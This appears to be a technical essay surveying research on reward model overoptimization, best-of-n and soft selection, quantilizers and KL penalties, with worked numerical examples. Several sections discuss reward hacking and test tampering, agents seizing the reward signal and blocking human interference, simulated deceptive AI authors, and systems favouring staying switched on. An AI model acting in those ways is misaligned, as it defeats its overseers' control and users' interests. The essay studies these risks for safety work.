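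If the answers differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if utility and error are independent and normal, the lead divides between them in proportion to their variances. With standard deviations of 2 for utility and 1 for error, the best of 100 answers scores 5.61 above the average, of which 4.49 is utility and 1.12 is error. The overestimate grows with n, but so does the utility, so overestimation alone doesn't make the answers worse. Answers get worse only if high scores are less trustworthy than ordinary ones, either because the errors are heavy-tailed or because they depend on the kind of output. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

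A small example shows how true utility can rise and then fall as n grows. For some prompt, 79% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a proxy reward and a true utility of 2. Another 20% are good, with 6 for both. The remaining 1% have a flaw that raises their proxy reward to 8, but their true utility is 0.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | 2.78 | 1% |
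| 5 | 4.87 | 4.48 | 4.9% |
| 12 | 5.99 | 5.08 | 11.4% |
| 100 | 7.27 | 2.20 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Up to n = 12, extra draws mostly replace mediocre answers with good ones. At n = 12, 94% of batches already contain an answer that is better than mediocre, so further draws mainly raise the chance of drawing a flawed one.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy to select answers or train a language model, and checked the results with the gold model.

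They describe the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets the later decline, and both vary by method and proxy. The best-of-n gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 (4 nats, or n of about 150), and the gain returns to zero at d = 4 (16 nats, or n of about 24 million). The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

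Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out different forms, and they note that the second can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores began to fall only after more selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Switching from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection but hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

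Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

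The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiments miss any error that it shares with the proxy. The curves also show averages, so a failure that occurs once in a million answers could become a thousand times as common without visibly changing them.

### How much data supports how much selection

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favor the logarithmic form over it.

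Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The theoretical model assumes that true rewards are independent and normal. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about any others. Selection can therefore do no better than find the best of these 2M answers, and the maximum of many normal draws grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. In this model, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and a KL budget much larger than ln M has no benefit.

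To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. Returns therefore clearly diminish, but the results for this proxy can't distinguish between the first two formulas. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M).

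Their proof also contains a remedy for the winner's curse. If the proxy reward of each answer is the average true reward given the comparison data, the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward are equal under every policy. An answer with little relevant comparison data gets a score near the average, so it can't be selected because of an inflated score. The gain then levels off instead of falling. Real reward models don't have this property, so several recent methods make the selection rule more cautious.

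### Coverage and pessimism

In their paper on best-of-n, Huang and colleagues ask how far it falls short of a good comparison policy. Their answer depends on *coverage*, C, the average density ratio of the comparison policy under its own outputs. A low C means that the base model already produces such outputs fairly often. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base distribution and R the top of the reward scale, which starts at zero. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall in true utility is at most about

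R × C/n + ε × √n

The first term reflects the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the comparison policy would produce. The second is the loss from selecting on the reward model's errors, and it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality because the average density ratio of best-of-n is at most n. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows in proportion to √n.

Choosing n to best balance the two terms gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the theoretical optimum is proportional to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate would therefore improve the best-of-n guarantee by a factor of only 100. If the comparison policy has a bounded density ratio, as a quantilizer does, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum.

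Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, applies the chi-squared penalty from fine-tuning without any training. The system draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate a cut-off λ. It then draws again, accepts each output with probability proportional to max(0, U(y) − λ), and returns the first one accepted. This approximates the optimal policy for that penalty. A larger penalty weight β lowers λ, which makes the selection more cautious. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method achieves the best possible dependence on ε and C. For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, because more draws only improve the approximation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n as n increased, but it did not fall under pessimism.

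Pessimism limits the largest density ratio to about 1 + R/β, regardless of the number of draws. But the best β for average utility is about ε/√C, which can be very small. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 10, this β is about 0.0032, and the limit on the ratio is about 317. Developers who need a limit of 10 have to set β to at least R/9, even if that lowers average utility.

### Choosing at random among the candidates

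*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps the n draws but makes the final choice random. The system picks candidate i with probability

e^(U(yi)/τ) / (e^(U(y1)/τ) + … + e^(U(yn)/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring candidates. When τ is near zero, the method is ordinary best-of-n, and when τ is very high, it returns a random candidate. As n grows with τ fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponentially tilted policy, which is the optimum of KL-regularised fine-tuning with β = τ.

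By the main theorem, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The relative shortfall in proxy reward shrinks at the same rate. But the constant grows quickly as τ falls. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes about 140 draws at τ = 0.5 and about 550,000 at τ = 0.1.

The theorem is about getting close to the tilted policy, which helps only if that policy is itself a good one. Nothing in it refers to true utility. The exact output distribution does imply a limit on the density ratio, though. With rewards between 0 and 1,

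largest density ratio ≤ n × e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + n − 1)

This never exceeds either n or e^(1/τ). With n = 100 and τ = 0.5, it is 6.9, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-n. At τ = 0.1 it is 99.6, so a low temperature removes nearly all of this protection.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues try to predict when true utility will fall. They prove that for a class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, average true utility changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "inevitability of reward hacking", although it allows for steady improvement.

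The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose that in the example above, one answer in a million has the highest score and a true utility of 10. Average true utility then rises to 5.08 at n = 12, falls to 0.01 at n = 1,000, and climbs to nearly 10 at n = 10 million, so it changes direction twice. Under best-of-n, average true utility is guaranteed to have a single turning point if true utility rises with the reward quantile up to some point and falls after it.

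As n grows, the average true utility of the selected output approaches that of the highest-scoring outputs. If some smaller n gives a higher average, the average must eventually fall. This happens in the original example, where the highest-scoring outputs have a true utility of 0 and a single random draw (n = 1) averages 2.78.

*HedgeTune*, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the turning point directly. Let v(u) be the average true utility of outputs at reward quantile u. For best-of-n, the turning point is the n that solves

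∫ v(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

The left-hand side is proportional to the rate at which average true utility changes with n. In the example, the solution is 12.2, which rounds to 12. HedgeTune needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come, for example, from a larger reward model that is too slow for everyday use. If v is irregular, HedgeTune could also return the wrong turning point.

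The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest scorer. Averaging the best-of-n density ratio over the number of draws gives

π(y)/π0(y) = (μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

The largest ratio is μ + 1, at the top of the ranking. This is also the average number of draws, so the worst case is the same as for best-of-n with the same compute. The advantage is that the method stays close to the tilted policy. When the two have the same average reward, their KL divergences from the base distribution differ by at most 0.007 nats. This bound holds when rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are after each score is replaced by its quantile. If a few raw scores are extremely high, a policy tilted by raw scores can behave very differently.

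In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong for only the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was the base model when the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout.

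### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no single degree of caution suits every prompt. Their method rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each candidate the weight

w(y) = [1 + (α − 1) × U(y)/τ]^(1/(α − 1))

before picking one at random in proportion to the weights. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 the weight grows in a straight line with the reward. The system sets α separately for each prompt by looking at the top √N of its N scores. If many scores are close to the maximum, α moves towards 2, and if only a few are, it moves towards 1.

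Hsu and colleagues call the first case a "heavy tail", though not in the usual sense, because their rewards have a fixed maximum. They derive an approximate upper limit on the loss of true utility and show that this limit is lower with linear weighting when high scores are plentiful, and with exponential weighting when they are scarce. The formula for estimating α from the observed scores is a heuristic, and they say the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates.

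Best-of-Tails was tested on maths, multiple-choice and general questions, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method and did not later decline.

The comparison may understate how well pessimism works. The linear rule that Hsu and colleagues analyse omits the cut-off λ that Huang and colleagues subtract from the reward, which makes it much weaker. In the example with mediocre, good and flawed answers, the linear rule achieves an average true utility of at most 3.62, while the version with the cut-off reaches 5.58. If the experiments used the weaker form, that would help explain why pessimism levelled off so early.

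Best-of-Tails returns one of N draws, so its density ratio never exceeds N. For a fixed α, the ratio also can't exceed the largest weight divided by the smallest. At τ = 0.1, this limit is 11 for α = 2 and 36 for α = 1.5, and it approaches 22,026 as α approaches 1. The method is therefore least cautious when high scores are scarce, and a lone high-scoring response may be the rare failure that developers worry about.

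### Bounding the reward

Another approach is to change the scores instead of the selection rule. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which rewards between 0 and B a developer should give a KL-regularised policy to maximise users' utility. They prove that it is best to give B to outputs whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to those below it, with the threshold equal to the resulting policy's average utility.

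Suppose outputs above the threshold have a total base probability of p, and let k = e^(B/β). Each then has a density ratio of k/(1 + p(k − 1)), which is less than both k and 1/p. This rule is a softened form of quantile truncation and approaches exact truncation as k grows. Unlike most of the other rules, it gives no extra weight to an output for scoring far above the threshold.

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is the user's real utility, so keeping B small is the only protection against reward errors. In the three-kind example, the threshold lies between the mediocre and good answers when B/β is below about 5.1. Above that value, the threshold moves past the good answers and the rule promotes only the flawed ones.

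Wang and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve and used the new rewards to steer text generation token by token. On one dataset, average reward was 2.95 for the base model, 3.26 with the original rewards, 3.29 with rewards capped at B, and 3.40 with the smooth curve. With a different decoding algorithm, capping lowered the average from 3.10 to 2.96. The same reward model steered the text and scored it, so these averages are weak evidence about true utility.

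GPT-4 rated their answers at least as good as those from the original rewards in about 67% of comparisons, but two equally good methods would get the same result if a third of comparisons were ties. The limit on the density ratio applies to whole outputs. Approximate token-by-token steering can exceed it because the ratios multiply along the text.

Bounding the reward affects ordinary best-of-n only if it creates ties, because the method uses only the ranking. In the three-kind example, a cap of 7 changes nothing. A cap of 6 makes good and flawed answers tie, and if the system breaks ties at random, it approaches sampling from the top 21% as n grows. Average true utility then rises towards 5.71 and never falls, and the density ratio stays below 4.8. This cap works so well because it is set exactly where the scores stop being reliable, a point developers would rarely know.

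### When the best n on average is too large

Now suppose one flawed answer in 10,000 also reveals someone's medical records. Such leaks occur once in a million draws from the base distribution, and each does harm of 1,000. The developers will accept at most five leaks per million answers.

At n = 12, leaks reduce average true utility by only 0.011, and 12 is still the best n. But n = 12 produces 11.4 leaks per million, more than twice the limit. The largest n that meets the limit is 5, where average true utility is 4.48, compared with 5.08 at n = 12.

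The table compares the methods on this example. Every setting except best-of-5 maximises its method's average true utility, before subtracting the harm from leaks. For soft best-of-n and pessimism, the table shows the limit of unlimited draws.

| Method | Average true utility | Leaks per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 | 5.08 | 11.4 |
| Best-of-5 | 4.48 | 4.9 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 13.1 draws on average | 5.01 | 12.3 |
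| Soft best-of-n, τ = 1.34 | 4.50 | 15.6 |
| Inference-time pessimism, β = 0.86 | 5.58 | 7.0 |
| Best-of-n with rewards capped at 6, many draws | 5.71 | 4.8 |

Pessimism does better than best-of-12 in both columns but still exceeds the limit of five leaks per million. Only best-of-5 and the capped version stay below it. Soft best-of-n does badly here because its exponential weighting strongly favours a score of 8 over a score of 6, though with few draws and a low temperature it would do slightly better than best-of-12. The ranking of the methods depends on the example. If the reward model scored the flawed answers low, all of the methods would be safer than the base model.

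The developers would almost never discover the conflict by tuning on real data. A calibration set of 12,600 answers has about a 1.3% chance of containing a leak, so HedgeTune would almost always recommend n = 12. The developers therefore have to calculate the largest acceptable density ratio separately, by dividing the failure rate they can tolerate by the base model's failure rate, and then tune for average utility only among settings within that limit.

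## When the base distribution is not safe

Every guarantee so far limits failures to some multiple of their rate under the base distribution, so it offers little protection if that rate is high. Imitation training gives much less reason to expect a low rate than one might think, although the usual argument is that the model learned to imitate people who don't do such things.

### A failure that barely affects the training loss

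Let πT be the trusted policy, meaning the careful people whose behaviour the base model imitates. Training minimises the average of −ln π0(y) over their outputs, which equals a constant plus KL(πT, π0). Suppose the trusted policy never produces an output in the unacceptable set B. The model does so once in 1,000 draws and is otherwise a perfect copy. Every output that the demonstrators might write then has 0.999 times its true probability, so the loss exceeds that of a perfect copy by

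−ln(0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats

A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 1/2 has a loss of 139 nats, and the flaw raises that by about 0.001 nats, or 7 parts in a million. If the loss on individual answers has a standard deviation of 10 nats, a test set needs about 100 million answers to bring the standard error of the average loss down to 0.001 nats.

Selection can turn this flaw into a serious problem. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may produce B 10% of the time, and best-of-100 may do so 9.5% of the time. The worst policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer produces B about 75% of the time.

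The loss penalizes the opposite mistake much more heavily. If the model gave zero probability to something the demonstrators do once in 1,000 times, its expected loss would be infinite. Training therefore strongly discourages leaving out anything the demonstrators do, but only weakly discourages adding things they don't.

An average loss also doesn't show where failures occur. If one training prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusual kind, and the model produces B half the time on those prompts, the average loss rises by only 0.0007 nats. But on those prompts, a method that doubles the probability of B makes B certain. If a kind of prompt never appears in the training data, the loss doesn't measure how the model behaves on it.

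### Close to the base, far from the demonstrator

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what this means for KL-regularised agents. The title summarises what a KL penalty is supposed to enforce. The paper appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Two policies can each have a tiny KL divergence from the base distribution while one has an infinite KL divergence from the other.

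The imitation example is already a case of this. Suppose the fine-tuned policy π is identical to the base model π0. Then KL(π, π0) is zero and KL(πT, π0) is 0.001 nats, but KL(π, πT) is infinite because π sometimes does what πT never does. The fine-tuning penalty keeps KL(π, π0) small, and imitation training keeps KL(πT, π0) small. Developers who want the model to stay close to the demonstrators need KL(π, πT) to be small, and neither procedure controls it.

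### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

The main theorem is about an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction with unlimited computing power. The imitator starts with every program for predicting the next action, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. It raises the weight of programs that predict the demonstrators well, and its forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts. Solomonoff induction is a standard picture of very careful and open-minded learning, though real training doesn't work this way.

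Now suppose something happens that has never happened before in the imitator's history. This event, E, could be that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Choose any target v below the highest expected proxy reward that an agent could achieve from that point. The theorem states that some policy beats the target with a KL divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, of less than

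Δ × ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. The three terms are for the proxy reward function, the event, and the product of v and ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers some general-purpose code for searching through policies. (As printed in 2024, the theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, but the proof supports this tighter limit.)

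To prove it, Cohen and colleagues give every program in the mixture a twin that behaves identically until E happens, then follows a policy that beats the target. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so the data before then can't change the ratio between their weights. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now follow the reward-seeking policy. The density ratio of that policy is therefore at most 2^Δ, and its KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2.

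This argument doesn't depend on whether the demonstrators are safe. They might never behave like the twins, but the imitator has no data on them after E and can't rule it out. The agent also doesn't have to act early. It can copy the base model, using none of its KL budget, until something unprecedented happens, and then use all of it.

The theorem is a safety concern only if near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, for example if an agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. A reward function that just adds up this signal also has a very short program, which makes K(U) small.

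How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of Δ, which Cohen and colleagues don't estimate. If Δ is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of code, the limit is 693 nats. An agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token would reach that limit in about 69,000 tokens. Even with a limit of 20 nats, the agent could switch to the reward-seeking policy about 3% of the time.

Limiting the density ratio protects much better against this threat. The proof guarantees only that the reward-seeking policy gets at least 2^−1000 of the imitator's belief, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would multiply that share by at most 100. But 2^−Δ is a minimum, and a real model may give harmful behaviour far more probability, in which case a quantilizer would multiply a rate that was already too high.

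### Why more data helps so slowly

More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but they may not make a larger KL budget safe. In the theorem, the amount of data matters mainly through K(E). As the history gets longer, the simplest events have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. As t grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come at time t eventually falls below every computable function that tends to infinity, including log log t. The proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T", which is always new when it happens. This event can be simple even when T is enormous, because some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions.

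The proof therefore relies on events that may be extremely far in the future, and an agent with a limited lifetime might never reach them. The paper's comparison with self-driving cars is a better practical argument. Developers of these cars keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets, and many of these conditions are easy to describe even if nobody had recorded them before.

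### Total variation is worse

Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs, is a worse regulariser than KL divergence, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. When an agent maximises reward under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise expected reward.

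Moving 10% of the probability gives a total variation distance of 0.1 wherever it goes, so the agent moves it all from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest-scoring one. In the programming example, where one program in a million scores 20 by tampering with its tests, this raises the average proxy reward from 3.82 to 5.62 and produces about 100 million harmful programs per billion. A KL penalty with β = 3 gives nearly the same average reward, 5.51, with 168,000 harmful programs per billion.

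KL divergence becomes infinite if the policy does anything that is impossible under the base distribution, while total variation may hardly change. KL regularisation therefore prevents failures to which the base distribution gives exactly zero probability. But a language model that samples from all its tokens gives practically every output some probability.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

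Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning trained only the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the score as a reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

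They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and penalties large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network with a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence over the whole episode. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

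The agents drifted towards empty replies. If the teacher said nothing, the student often said nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit in the transcript, each with its own reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and then needed very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

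GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so more optimisation clearly produced worse conversations in the judge's view.

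In another test, Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes to 512 tokens without increasing the total KL budget, which halved the average KL divergence per token. This did not reduce the share of empty replies, which stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. The agent incurs the KL penalty for changing the conversation only once, so a longer episode gives it more time to benefit. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* has a similar intuition, that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain a model's longer-term plans.

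Cohen and colleagues think the base model gave silence more probability than its training data would justify. A policy that always produces a kind of conversation found once in 22,000 times has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and they find it implausible that even one conversation in 22,000 in such data would have a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." But this is a guess about data they did not examine. Their argument also applies most directly to an agent that always falls silent. If an agent did so half the time, the argument would work only if such conversations were rarer than one in two billion. Web text also contains worksheets and templates with blank lines for each speaker, so the base model may have been imitating its data correctly. The data would then be a poor stand-in for a careful teacher, which is just as bad for safety.

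Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that it doesn't directly confirm their theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and both it and the training process are too weak to show the full effect. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. The experiment does support the claim that reinforcement learning can, with little KL divergence, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow.

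### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the base model instead of the penalty. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives an action some probability if any of its remaining hypotheses does, whereas a *pessimistic* imitator gives it only the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. The pessimistic imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda.

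The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For example, if three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α = 0.2, the imitator keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.

| Action | First hypothesis (0.6) | Second (0.3) | Third (0.1) | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
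|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.60 |
| Unusual | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.194 | 0.09 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0 | 0.31 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.69. With the remaining probability of 0.31, the imitator takes no action and hands the decision to a person.

The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator does, as long as the demonstrator is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator will do it either. A limit on density ratios carries over too, so a policy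 that makes no action more than ten times as probable as the imitator does also makes no action more than ten times as probable as the demonstrator does. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

With probability at least 1 − δ, the demonstrator stays among the kept hypotheses forever if α is less than δ times the demonstrator's initial weight. If the shortest program for the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long and δ is 0.01, α must be below about 10^−303. The imitator would then keep a vast number of hypotheses, which would disagree more often. Even in the small example, setting α to 0.05 brings back the third hypothesis and raises the chance of asking for help from 31% to 61%.

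Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But the probability could still fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody can yet build this imitator. The exact version requires a search over every possible program, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this method without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that a system tied to human behaviour may miss much of what a superhuman one could do, including good solutions no demonstrator would have tried.

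### Unusual simulated authors

A language model is trained on text from many people, so it doesn't imitate one trusted demonstrator. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers prompting such a model to write as a good person doing some task, then selecting the best of many answers. When sampled once, the model should be about as safe and capable as a random good person, but it might instead write as someone who wrongly thinks they are good.

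Jermyn worries that stronger selection changes who the model is simulating. The best of a great many answers about biology might be what a real biologist would write on their best day, what a biologist too brilliant to exist would write, or what a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be a good human biologist.

A made-up example shows how quickly the mix of authors behind top-scoring answers can change as tasks get harder. Suppose the model writes as an ordinary person 99% of the time, as an expert about 1% of the time, and as a deceptive AI once in a million draws. On an easy task, 10% of ordinary people, 90% of experts and every deceptive AI reach the top score, so about 9 in a million top-scoring answers come from a deceptive AI. On a very hard task, ordinary people never succeed, experts succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and the deceptive AI always succeeds, so half of the top-scoring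 answers come from the deceptive AI.

The quantilizer's bound accounts for this. Only two answers in a million reach the top score on the hard task, so q is 0.000002 and the bound on the probability of a deceptive answer is one half. But developers don't know how often the model writes as a deceptive AI, and they may choose a small q because the task is hard.

A prompt can have the same effect without any selection. If developers ask for an answer by someone who has already solved the hard problem, an accurate predictor would again write as a deceptive AI half the time. The density ratio would be 1 because nothing is selected, but that prompt's own base distribution is unsafe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that asking for more means conditioning the model on something less likely, which makes it riskier to rely on what the model simulates. The paper also notes that the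 risk can be worth taking. If the model considers it unlikely that a malign superintelligent AI already exists, conditioning on a good outcome may do much better than hoping for one.

One commenter on Jermyn's post expected the statistical trade-off between selection and safety to be fairly unimportant, and was more worried that the training distribution itself isn't safe. In the example, these are two parts of the same problem, since selection is dangerous only because the deceptive author is already in that distribution. Another commenter said the guarantee fails if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, Taylor's k/q bound needs only a small average cost, though that is hard to establish when individual costs are unlimited.

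Another suggestion was to ask only for the work of a fairly good biologist, and to retrain the model on its own outputs so that the standard for "fairly good" gradually rises. This might avoid a sudden jump to simulating a deceptive AI. Jermyn did not find this very comforting, because a series of small steps could also lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model.

### A uniform base distribution

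Some selection methods don't start from human behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, analyse a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every achievable outcome the same probability. They show that for most utility functions, this quantilizer favours the larger of two sets of outcomes. This matters because a system that stays switched on, or has more resources, can usually bring about more outcomes.

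Suppose a system is switched off in one of 501 possible outcomes and still running in the other 500. For any utility function, consider all the ways of reassigning its values among the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's result implies that the reassignments that make the quantilizer more likely to end up running than switched off outnumber those that do the opposite by at least 500 to 1. They prove the same for best-of-n with uniform draws, and for several other decision rules, including one that minimises utility.

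In this example, the base distribution leaves the system running 99.8% of the time before any selection. A limit on the density ratio can't help when the unwanted outcome is the normal one. If the base distribution instead imitated people who let themselves be replaced 99.9% of the time when asked, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would resist replacement at most 1% of the time.

The result counts utility functions but doesn't show which ones developers are likely to choose. It also concerns choosing outcomes at random, which is very different from choosing actions at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A language model that picked its tokens uniformly would write gibberish and achieve nothing, so a model's danger comes from its ability to bring about the outcome that the selection rule picks.

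### A base that is already fine-tuned

The "base" in a KL penalty is often a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising such training, first trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its validation results start to decline. It then measures KL divergence from this best version instead of the original model, and notes that this matches practice in long training runs.

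Comparing each round of fine-tuning only with the previous model can hide a growing failure rate. Suppose the original model fails once in a million draws, and a first round of fine-tuning raises this to once in 100, with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats from the original. Developers make the result their new base, and a second round raises the rate to one in ten, with a divergence of 0.14 nats from the new base. Each round looks like a small change, and the two divergences add up to 0.23 nats. But the final model's divergence from the original is 1.06 nats. It can exceed the sum because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

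An already fine-tuned base can also be safer than the original. If earlier training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, its failure rate may be far below the original's, and any later selection will start from that lower rate. Developers therefore need a failure rate estimate for the model they select from, not for an earlier version.

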